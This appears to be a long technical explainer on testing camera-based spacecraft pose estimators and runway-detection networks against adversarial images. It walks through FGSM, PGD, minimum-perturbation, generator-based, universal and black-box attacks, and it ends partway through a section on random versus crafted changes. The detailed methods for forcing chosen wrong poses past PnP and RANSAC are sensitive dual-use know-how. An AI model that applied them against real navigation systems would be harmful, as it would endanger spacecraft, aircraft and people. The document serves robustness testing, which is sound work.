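# Testing image-based aerospace AI against deliberately misleading inputs

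## How a spacecraft estimates pose from a camera image

Spacecraft pose estimation means working out where one spacecraft is relative to another and which way it is facing. The pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, or attitude. Usually, the approaching spacecraft, called the chaser, carries a camera and needs the pose of the spacecraft it is approaching, called the target. Engineers increasingly use neural networks for this, and similar networks can locate a runway from a landing aircraft. A network that tolerates noise, glare and blur can still give a badly wrong answer when somebody slightly alters the image in a way computed to mislead it. Ordinary accuracy tests do not check for that failure, so engineers need to test for it separately.

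Pose estimation is easier when the target is cooperative. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2025) describes a target as cooperative if it carries known markers or a communication link to the chaser. A dead satellite has neither, so the chaser must rely on its own sensors. Many recent designs use a single camera because it is cheap and light and uses little power. By comparison, a docking lidar (a laser ranging sensor) cited in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) weighs at least 12 kg and draws about 71 W.

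A wrong pose estimate can spoil the approach. A chaser that overestimates the range brakes too late, while one that underestimates it brakes early and uses propellant it may need later. An attitude error can bring the chaser in towards a solar panel instead of the docking port. Close to the target, it must also stay inside an approach corridor and outside keep-out zones despite imperfect relative navigation, according to engineers quoted in Universe Today's *An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions*. Each mission therefore has a pose tolerance, the largest position or attitude error it can accept at a given range.

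In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft hit a satellite, MUBLCOM, after responding to incorrect navigation data. DART was supposed to manoeuvre near MUBLCOM on a 24-hour mission. According to NASA's overview of the mishap, it used much more propellant than expected and after about 11 hours detected that its supply had run out. It had already hit MUBLCOM when it began its retirement manoeuvres, although nobody knew this yet. The investigation board blamed excessive thruster firing in response to the incorrect data, and its chairman described a fault in the GPS receiver, as SpaceDaily's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap* reported. DART's camera was not at fault, but a wrong pose from a camera would also give a spacecraft incorrect navigation data to act on.

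### From exposure to thruster command

Much of the research uses SPEED, the Spacecraft Pose Estimation Dataset, whose images show a satellite named Tango. *Satellite Pose Estimation with Deep Landmark Regression and Nonlinear Pose Refinement* (2019) describes the images as greyscale and 1920 × 1200 pixels, with the Earth behind the satellite in half of them. One such image passes through the following steps.

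Space has no air to scatter sunlight, so shadows in the camera image go black and bare metal saturates. Parts of the target may therefore show no usable detail.

A detector then draws a bounding box around the target, and software crops the frame to that box and resizes the crop to the fixed size that the pose network accepts. Cropping is necessary because the target's apparent size varies widely. In SPEED, the distance to the target ranges from 3 to 40.5 m and the side of the box from 27 to 1,432 pixels, according to *Real-Time, Flight-Ready, Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Monocular Imagery* (2021). Shrinking the whole frame to 224 pixels across would leave the smallest targets about 3 pixels wide. At close range, however, resizing the crop loses detail. If a crop 1,432 pixels wide is shrunk to 448, each input pixel spans more than 3 pixels across the original frame.

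The network turns the crop into a pose, either alone or with the help of a geometric solver. Engineers usually train it on the ground with images rendered from a computer model of the target, then upload the trained weights to the chaser. The domain gap, the difference between these synthetic images and real ones, reduces accuracy. *A survey on deep learning-based monocular spacecraft pose estimation* (Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the main obstacles to using such networks on real missions.

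The pose then goes to a navigation filter, which combines it with earlier estimates and a model of how the two spacecraft move. This can reduce the effect of a single bad reading. Guidance software compares the result with the planned path and commands the thrusters. The thrusters move the chaser, which changes what the camera sees next, so an error in one frame can affect all the frames after it.

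This loop ran in orbit on the Remora mission, in which the company Starfish Space steered one spacecraft to about 1,250 m from another using a single visible-light camera as the only sensor (Bergin, 2025, *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space*). Onboard software estimated relative position from the images, calculated a trajectory and commanded the thrusters. The target's attitude matters little at that distance but a great deal for docking. Starfish's prototype Otter Pup 2 had come within 25 m of its target by late October 2026 but had not yet attempted to dock, according to Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*. NASA had also planned to inspect up to four inoperable objects with another Starfish spacecraft that used computer vision, but a radio fault ended that mission before its first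 rendezvous.

### Direct regression, and keypoints with PnP

The most direct design, called direct regression, trains a network to output the pose itself. A current example, *FastPose-ViT* (Ancey, Price and colleagues, 2025), is built on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

A crop does not show where it came from in the full frame, so the network used by Ancey and colleagues predicts intermediate values that fixed formulas convert into the final pose. For position, it predicts how far the target's centre lies from the crop's centre, as a fraction of the crop's width and height, along with a depth value scaled for the zoom that cropping introduces. The formulas then use the crop's size and location to recover position in metres. For attitude, the network predicts the target's apparent attitude. An object near the edge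 of the frame looks slightly rotated even when its true attitude has not changed, so a further formula removes this effect. The whole pipeline takes 75 ms per frame on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded processor.

In the other main design, the network locates keypoints, which are known physical points on the target such as the corners of its body. A geometric calculation called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) then computes the pose from their image locations. Church and Nikolian's recent system uses 11 keypoints on Tango, at the eight corners of the body and the tips of three antennas. For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, a 112 × 112 grid of scores that should peak where the keypoint lies in the crop.

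PnP relies on the pinhole camera model. A point at sideways position X, vertical position Y and depth Z, measured from the camera, appears at the pixel

x = f·X/Z + cₓ,  y = f·Y/Z + c_y,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (cₓ, c_y) is the point where the camera's axis meets the image. The solver knows where each keypoint sits on the target. It looks for the rotation R and translation T that make the projected keypoints land as close as possible to the locations from the network, typically by minimising

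Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − π(R·Pᵢ + T)‖²,

where Pᵢ is the position of keypoint i on the target, pᵢ is its measured pixel location and π is the projection above. Each keypoint supplies two equations for the six unknowns. Three keypoints can still leave up to four possible poses, so practical systems use more. Many add a routine that discards keypoints inconsistent with the rest.

Ancey and colleagues call the keypoint-and-PnP design "hybrid" because it combines learning with geometry, while Legrand and colleagues use the word only for networks that output both keypoints and a direct pose.

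Keypoint systems are currently the most accurate. Pose estimation methods are usually compared on SPEED+, a successor to SPEED that contains synthetic training images and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a Tango mock-up. Some of the photographs imitate harsh direct sunlight ("sunlamp"), and the others imitate the softer light reflected by the Earth ("lightbox"). Church and Nikolian's best configuration had a mean attitude error of 1.17° on lightbox and 1.56° on sunlamp, with median position errors of 2.5 and 3.4 cm at distances of 2.5 to 9.6 m. They reported errors above 11° for recent direct-regression methods, including FastPose-ViT.

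Ancey and colleagues attribute their deficit partly to rival teams that tuned their training to the hidden test images or built custom training sets. This cannot fully explain the deficit, because Church and Nikolian also trained a small keypoint network, about a quarter the size of FastPose-ViT, on the official synthetic images alone, and its errors averaged 3.6° and 5.2°. However, Church and Nikolian used the true pose to crop the images in all their laboratory tests, which gave their network a large advantage because no detector errors affected its results.

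### Measuring the error

A SPEED label consists of a translation vector and a unit quaternion, as *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) describes. A unit quaternion is a set of four numbers, with squares that sum to one, that encodes a rotation. If T and q are the true values and T̂ and q̂ the estimates, the position error is the straight-line distance

E_T = ‖T̂ − T‖₂,

and the attitude error is the angle of the single rotation that would carry the estimated attitude onto the true one:

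E_R = 2·arccos(|⟨q̂, q⟩|).

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching components. The formula takes the absolute value because q and −q describe the same rotation. If the true quaternion is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the estimate is (cos 5°, sin 5°, 0, 0), the sum is cos 5° and the attitude error is 10°.

Benchmarks usually report averages of these errors, which can hide the rare, large failures that matter most to a mission. Church and Nikolian's best configuration failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often near-black or glare-saturated ones, with attitude errors above 30° in many cases. Tango is nearly symmetrical, and the network often placed the keypoints in mirror image. Most of these poses had a plausible distance, so a simple range check would have caught only one per lighting condition. Nobody had chosen the images to cause failures, but in one of their smaller models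 such frames made up 0.43% of the lightbox set and raised the mean attitude error from 1.51° to 1.90°.

### What one pixel costs

The pinhole model also shows how an error in the image becomes an error in metres. Suppose that a feature of true length L faces the camera at range Z. It spans ℓ = f·L/Z pixels, so the range is

Z = f·L/ℓ.

If the measured length is off by a small amount Δℓ, the range is off by about Z²·Δℓ/(f·L), which grows with the square of the distance. Sideways error grows only in proportion to distance, with a one-pixel error in the image shifting the estimated sideways position by Z/f.

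A focal length of 3,000 pixels is realistic. *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Rendezvous Using Neural Networks* (2019) lists the SPEED camera's focal length as 17.6 mm and its pixel width as 5.86 µm, which works out at 3,003 pixels. For a feature 1 m long:

| Range | Feature spans | Range error per pixel | Sideways error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 100 pixels | 0.30 m | 0.010 m |
| 10 m | 300 pixels | 0.03 m | 0.003 m |
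| 5 m | 600 pixels | 0.008 m | 0.002 m |

Attitude estimates are also sensitive to small pixel errors. At 30 m, a feature that measures 99 pixels instead of 100 could be 0.3 m farther away, or still at 30 m but tilted by about 8°, since cos 8° is roughly 0.99. A single length is not enough to distinguish the two, so PnP uses many keypoints at once. Independent errors in those keypoints partly cancel, but errors that push all the keypoints outward together make the target's estimated distance too short.

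The formula works only if L is known. When the spacecraft is unfamiliar, a small one nearby can look the same in a single image as a large one far away. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) has the network estimate only the change in pose between images, without absolute scale, and recovers the range from deliberate attitude manoeuvres by the chaser.

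### The same problem on a landing approach

An aircraft on final approach can use its camera in much the same way, with the runway as the target. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this purpose. It describes the aircraft's position by its distance along the approach and two path angles, and its attitude by yaw, pitch and roll, which again makes six numbers. Its labels are the pixel coordinates of the four runway corners, which can serve as keypoints for PnP if the runway's dimensions and the camera's properties are known.

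Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the aircraft's position from the runway's corners is sensitive to small errors in locating them. Their approaches begin 3 nautical miles out, where a runway 45 m wide spans only about 24 pixels in a camera with a 3,000-pixel focal length. If range were judged from that width alone, a one-pixel error would shift the estimate by about 230 m. The runway's full length and other instruments would help reduce this error.

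### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. The altered image may look unchanged to a person. To say how large a change is, researchers subtract the original image from the altered one, which leaves a list of differences δ₁, δ₂, and so on, one for each pixel. They then reduce the list to a single number, a norm. Two norms are common:

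- The L∞ norm is the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|. It limits how far any one pixel may change, and every pixel may change by that much.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, √(Σ δᵢ²). It limits the total change, which may fall on a few pixels or spread over all of them.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that an attack's perturbation may have. It means little without the pixel scale, because some software stores brightness from 0 to 255 and some from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second.

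The choice of norm matters as much. In a greyscale crop of 448 × 448 pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, changing every pixel by 2 of the 255 brightness steps gives an L∞ norm of 0.008 and an L2 norm of 3.5. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on both, so it is the smaller change by L2 but much the larger by L∞. The L2 norm of a uniform change also depends on the number of pixels, so a budget should state the image size and whether it applies to the full camera frame or the resized crop.

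A pose estimate always has some error, unlike a category label, which is either right or wrong, so a test has to state how much error counts as failure. The natural threshold is the pose tolerance. An adversarial example against a pose estimator is an image within the budget ε that pushes the position or attitude error past that tolerance. How far the keypoints have to move depends on the range. With the 1 m feature above and a range tolerance of 0.3 m, an error of about one pixel in the feature's length is enough at 30 m, but about nine pixels are needed at 10 m. If the mission tightens the tolerance to 0.03 m at 10 m, one pixel is again enough.

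## How crafted inputs are computed

Neural networks learn by repeatedly reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong their outputs are. In training, software calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attacker can run the same calculation on the image instead. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the pixels to push the loss up. Formally, the attacker wants to

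maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original image, δ the list of pixel changes, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. Every pixel of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that many attacks are different ways of approximating this maximisation. Approximation is usually necessary because the loss of a large network varies too irregularly for anyone to be sure of finding its highest point. So although a successful attack proves that a network fails on some image, an unsuccessful one does not prove that no such image exists.

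### One step: the Fast Gradient Sign Method

For very small changes, the loss behaves almost like a straight line in each pixel:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i, and the slopes together form the gradient, ∇L. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The best choice is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

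x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L).

This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs only one gradient calculation and raises the loss by about ε·(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). With an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes this variant.

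A camera with four pixels is enough to work through the method by hand. Suppose that software estimates the range to a target, in metres, as

Ẑ = 5.6 + 12x₁ − 8x₂ + 6x₃ − 14x₄.

The image (0.60, 0.20, 0.50, 0.30) gives 5.6 + 7.2 − 1.6 + 3.0 − 4.2 = 10.0 m, which is the true range. An attacker who wants the chaser to overestimate the range can use Ẑ itself as the loss, so the slopes are 12, −8, 6 and −14. With ε = 0.01, FGSM brightens the first and third pixels by 0.01 and darkens the other two by the same amount. The new image is (0.61, 0.19, 0.51, 0.29), and the estimate rises by 0.01 × (12 + 8 + 6 + 14) = 0.40 m, to 10.4 m. If the pose tolerance is 0.3 m, this is an adversarial example, although no pixel has changed by more than 3 of the 255 brightness steps. Because this estimator is linear, no change of at most 0.01 per pixel can raise the estimate further.

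Real images have far more pixels, which helps the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a budget of ε per input can move the output of a linear model by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The budget limits each pixel separately and does not tighten as n grows, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known example, changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image altered a photograph's classification. They also tested a network on handwritten digits with a much larger budget, 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

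### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A neural network is not linear, and the slopes at the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Many networks are built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose that the range estimator contains one such unit, which subtracts

40·max(0, x₃ − 0.505)

from the estimate. At the original image x₃ is 0.50, so the unit is off and the slopes are the same as before. FGSM therefore produces the same altered image. This time, however, raising x₃ to 0.51 switches the unit on, and it takes 0.20 m off the estimate. The result is 10.2 m, which is within the tolerance, and a tester who used only FGSM would pass the estimator.

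Taking smaller steps and recalculating the slopes after each one gives a different result. With steps of 0.004:

| Step | Change to the four pixels | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10.00 m |
| 1 | +0.004, −0.004, +0.004, −0.004 | 10.16 m |
| 2 | +0.008, −0.008, +0.008, −0.008 | 10.20 m |
| 3 | +0.010, −0.010, +0.004, −0.010 | 10.36 m |

After the second step the unit is on, and the slope for the third pixel has changed from 6 to −34. The third step therefore darkens that pixel again. The other three pixels would have moved by 0.012 in total, so the attack cuts their changes back to the budget of 0.010. The estimate is now wrong by 0.36 m, and the estimator fails the test.

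This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs the loss instead of descending it. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current image, and move every pixel by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set, by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to between 0 and 1.
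4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and keep the image with the highest loss.
5. Start again from other random points, and keep the worst image found overall.

With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole list of changes until its length is ε. If the step size α is too small, the attack may never reach the edge of the budget, and if it is too large, the attack keeps overshooting the images it should find. Random restarts help because a climb from one starting point can end on a minor peak.

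Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a network they had trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy fell to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% with 20 steps. On handwritten digits, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 91.8% to 89.3% when they used 20 random starts instead of one.

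Other measurements suggest that the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate within typical budgets. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also considerably less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which makes a single step less reliable in the direction the attacker cares about.

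### The smallest change that causes a failure

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the largest error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round: they fixed the failure and looked for the smallest change that causes it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is a function that drops to zero or below only when the attack has succeeded. They wrote f for classifiers, but a version for pose is easy to construct. If E is the pose error and τ the tolerance, f can be max(0, τ − E), which reaches zero when the error reaches the tolerance.

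The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack barely changes the image and fails if c is too small, but changes the image more than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. To keep every pixel valid, they wrote its new value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimised w instead. They then rounded the pixels to whole brightness steps. Rounding may erase changes this small, and where it weakened an attack, they could repair the attack by adjusting single pixels.

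They also built versions for other norms, which *Feature Squeezing* (2017) summarises. The L∞ version lowers a limit on how much any pixel can change until it can no longer find a solution. Another version restricts how many pixels change by repeatedly freezing the ones that matter least.

Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which take more effort to compute, succeeded against it on every image they tried. They also fooled one photograph classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

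For pose estimation, a minimum-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change to each image that pushes the pose error past the tolerance. Testers could then see how the size of this change varies with range or lighting without choosing a single perturbation budget beforehand. The size found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better attack might find a smaller change.

### Attacks prepared in advance

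An optimisation that takes thousands of steps per image is too slow for live video. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, does most of the work beforehand. It trains a second network, the generator, to take in an image and output a perturbation. Its training loss is

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge.

L_adv is low when the altered image fools the network under attack. L_GAN is low when a third network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish the altered image from a real one. L_hinge penalises perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen limit.

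The attacker needs access to the target network only while training the generator, so Xiao and colleagues call the setting "semi-whitebox". Their generator produced 1,000 altered images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. On handwritten digits, the generator's attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, or 91.1% without the discriminator.

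A universal perturbation is simpler still, because the attacker adds the same δ to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current δ did not fool the network on a photograph, they calculated the smallest extra change that would, added it to δ and projected the total back into the budget. They went through the set repeatedly until δ fooled the network often enough.

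"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" describes how to compute a single perturbation, δ, that changes a network's labels for most photographs it is added to. When computed from 10,000 photographs with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, δ changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of new photographs, depending on the network. Even a δ computed from 500 photographs changed more than 30% of labels on one network. For a pose estimator, the equivalent would be one fixed pattern that pushes the error past the tolerance in most frames of an approach. An attacker able to alter the image data would not need to know what the next frame would show.

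### Attacks without the weights

A black-box attacker cannot calculate the gradient, because the calculation needs the network's weights. The attacker can instead use transfer, which means training a substitute network, called a surrogate, computing adversarial examples against it and using them on the real one. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on a network called VGG-19, and it changed more than 53% of labels on each of the five other networks they tested.

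How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD, and 64.2% accurate when the altered images came from a second copy trained the same way. When the images came from a copy trained only on ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 86.0%, barely lower than on unaltered images. A failed transfer attack may therefore mean only that the tester picked a poor surrogate.

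The other workaround is to query the real network and observe how its output changes. With the original four-pixel estimator, an attacker could brighten one pixel at a time by 0.01 and measure the change in estimated range. Brightening the first pixel would add 0.12 m, revealing a weight of 12, and after four such queries the attacker would know all four weights. Estimating a single gradient this way for a 448 × 448 pixel crop would take 200,704 queries, so practical attacks use fewer. Square Attack tries random changes and uses the network's scores to guide the search, without estimating a gradient. A pose estimator may be particularly exposed to such attacks because its outputs are continuous numbers, and even a small shift in them shows the attacker whether a change helped.

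Attackers can also combine the two approaches. Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate the outputs of a network they could only query, then trained AdvGAN against the surrogate. The attack succeeded on 10.3% and 13.3% of images against two CIFAR-10 networks when the surrogate was trained once on ordinary images. Success rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when they kept querying the real network with the altered images and updating the surrogate.

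### AutoAttack and the case for several attacks

A weak attack can easily make a network look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, as two common causes. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct category. When the classifier is almost certain, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided one such network's internal scores by a constant, which did not change any of its decisions, and PGD then found many more failures. The network had looked more robust than it was because of gradient masking, in which useful gradients disappear but the inputs that cause failure remain.

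Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD called Auto-PGD, with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls and continues from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct category and a chosen wrong one. The loss divides this gap by another difference between scores, so scaling all the scores up or down has no effect.
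- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another category. Its original paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also recommends random restarts.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and the network fails on an image if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 networks from published defence papers, excluding randomised defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them, and one network with a reported accuracy of 64.25% scored zero.

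Individual attacks sometimes failed completely on networks that were vulnerable to other attacks, so a tester who picked the wrong one could have approved a vulnerable network. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but fell to 0% with the other loss. On another network, FAB found no failures, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

AutoAttack is still a common test for image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per network. The paper also repeats older advice to check that attacks have converged and to include adaptive attacks, which a tester designs specifically for the defence being tested.

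Passing AutoAttack is only a minimum requirement, as Croce and Hein stress. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used software to assemble combinations of attacks and ran them against 45 leading defences. For 29 of the defences, these combinations gave a stronger test than the one behind the best known result.

AutoAttack does not run unmodified on a pose estimator because three of its four parts use the scores of competing categories, which a pose estimator does not have. However, the step-size rule in Auto-PGD works with any loss, and Square Attack could use the pose error as its score. A tester could build a comparable set of attacks from these parts.

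### Choosing a loss for pose

A pose error can grow in any direction, so the attacker must choose which errors to pursue. An untargeted attack maximises the distance between the estimated pose and the true pose, while a targeted attack minimises the distance between the estimated pose and a wrong pose the attacker has chosen.

If an untargeted attack uses squared range error, (Ẑ − Z)², as its loss, the error on the clean image decides the attack's direction, however small that error is. The gradient of this loss is 2(Ẑ − Z) times the gradient of the estimate, so FGSM raises an estimate that is slightly high, lowers one that is slightly low, and does nothing when the estimate is exactly right. A thorough test should therefore push the range estimate both up and down.

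Attitude has a similar complication, because the slope of the arccos in its error formula grows without limit as the estimate approaches the true attitude. A smoother choice is 1 − ⟨q̂, q⟩², which is zero for a perfect estimate and largest when the attitude is wrong by 180°. An attacker targeting position and attitude together also has to combine metres with degrees. Dividing each error by its tolerance solves this, because a value above 1 in either error then means failure.

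Once the attacker has defined a loss, attacking a direct-regression network is much like attacking a classifier, because gradients can pass from the pose back to the crop. Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, applied iterated FGSM, AdvGAN and an optimisation-based attack to spacecraft pose estimation. If the attacker alters the full camera frame, the calculation must also account for the detector and the resizing, because a change that moves the bounding box changes the pose network's entire input.

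### Attacking keypoints and PnP

Keypoint systems contain steps that block the gradient. Software often takes a keypoint's location to be the highest-scoring cell of its heatmap. A small change in the scores usually leaves the same cell on top, so the location does not move and the gradient is zero. The attacker can replace this step with an average of all the cell positions, weighted towards the highest scores, which changes smoothly as the scores change. The attacker can also use a loss on the heatmap itself that raises the score at a wrong cell and lowers it at the right one.

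The geometric solver poses a different problem. Its usual routine for discarding inconsistent keypoints, RANSAC, solves for the pose from small random subsets and keeps the solution that fits most of the other keypoints. It either accepts or rejects each keypoint, and these decisions have no useful gradient. An attacker can still get around the solver in at least two ways, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) go too far in *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* when they conclude that the lack of a useful gradient makes white-box attacks on such systems impossible.

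The simplest method is to work backwards from a chosen wrong pose. The attacker knows where the keypoints sit on the target, so they can use the pinhole formula to calculate the pixel at which each would appear if the wrong pose were true. They then only have to move each heatmap peak to that pixel, and no gradient has to pass through PnP. If this succeeds, RANSAC offers little protection, because the false keypoints all fit the same wrong pose.

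For the 1 m feature at 10 m, moving each end inwards by only about 4.4 pixels adds 0.3 m to the range. In a 448-pixel-wide crop kept at its original scale, each cell of a 112 × 112 heatmap is 4 pixels wide, so each peak has to move by little more than one cell.

An attacker can also estimate the missing gradient. With 11 keypoints, PnP receives 22 coordinates. The attacker changes each one slightly and reruns PnP, which takes 22 extra runs and shows how strongly the pose depends on each coordinate. Multiplying these estimates by the network's gradients gives the gradient of the pose error with respect to every pixel. The attacker holds RANSAC's selection of keypoints fixed during this calculation, then updates it after each step.

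### One attack, several pose methods

Zhang and colleagues developed U6DA, a black-box attack on pose estimation that uses a segmentation network as its surrogate. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to an object. They chose it because they reasoned that every pose method must first find the object's location and outline in the image.

For each image, U6DA first calculates an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that contribute most to the segmentation. The map is a weighted sum of the network's internal feature maps, and each weight depends on how strongly that feature map affects the object's score. U6DA then makes a copy of the attention map and shifts it by 110 to 160 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Finally, it alters the image so that the attention map moves towards the shifted copy, minimising

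L = ‖M_adv − M_shifted‖₁,

the sum of the differences between the two maps. It takes five gradient-sign steps and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The L∞ budget is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Tests of the altered images used Linemod, a dataset of 13 objects such as a drill and a lamp. A pose counted as correct if it placed the points of the object's 3D model, on average, no further from their true positions than 10% of the object's diameter.

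| Network | How it estimates pose | Correct, original images | Correct, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDR-Net | Direct regression | 93.69% | 0.35% |
| CDPN | Matches each pixel to a point on the object, then PnP | 88.85% | 11.05% |
| PVNet | Keypoints, then PnP | 85.34% | 18.60% |
| FFB6D | Colour image and depth | 99.78% | 89.45% |
| PVN3D | Colour image and depth | 99.32% | 93.05% |
| DenseFusion | Colour image and depth | 95.34% | 94.79% |

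The choice of loss made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues compared three attacks on PVNet for a single object, using the same surrogate. PVNet's accuracy fell from 99.52% on the original images to 19.65% under U6DA, 51.93% under a standard iterated FGSM attack, and 91.18% under an attack meant to transfer between tasks. The size of the change to the images therefore cannot alone explain U6DA's success. The choice of surrogate also mattered, with accuracy ranging from 16.27% to 46.12% across four segmentation networks. Combining surrogates did not reliably strengthen the attack, and using all four left accuracy at 40.69%.

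PnP and RANSAC did not stop the attack, although both networks that used them did better than GDR-Net. Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct regression is more vulnerable because a small change to the input can directly bias the output. They tested only one network of each kind, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the design from other differences between the networks.

Training GDR-Net with more realistic computer-generated images raised its accuracy on the original images from 47.39% to 56.15% on a harder version of the dataset with partly hidden objects. Under attack, however, its accuracy was 5.44%, compared with 9.57% for the version trained on simpler synthetic images. These results are relevant to spacecraft because engineers train most spacecraft networks on renderings.

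The networks that also used depth were much more robust, but U6DA altered only the colour image, not the depth measurements. A chaser with a single camera has no such measurements. The surrogate had also learned from images of the same objects, so an attacker without a model or pictures of the target might do worse. U6DA also doesn't control which wrong pose the network outputs. *6DAttack* (2025) made both PnP-based and end-to-end networks output chosen wrong poses, but did so by tampering with their training.

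## Why robustness to random corruption does not imply robustness to crafted inputs

Engineers commonly check a neural network that processes camera images by adding noise, blur or glare to the images and measuring how much its accuracy falls. This tests corruption robustness, which is how well the network keeps its accuracy under changes not designed to mislead it. A network can pass easily and still fail on a crafted change many times smaller than the noise. This is mainly because an image has so many pixels that a random change almost never lines up with the pattern the network's output is most sensitive to.

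### Random and crafted changes to a linear output

Suppose that an output depends linearly on the image, like the range estimate from the four-pixel camera in the previous section:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b.

Here d is the number of pixel values and w is the list of weights. If a change δ has length ρ, measured by the L2 norm, the output moves by

w·δ = ρ‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between δ and w. An attacker who knows the weights can point the change straight along w. Then cos θ is 1 and the output moves by ρ‖w‖, the most that any change of this length can achieve.

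For a random change, cos θ is usually tiny. If we rotate the axes so that one of them lies along w, cos θ is one of the d coordinates of a random unit vector. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and a random change typically moves the output by about ρ‖w‖/√d, while the crafted change moves it √d times as far.

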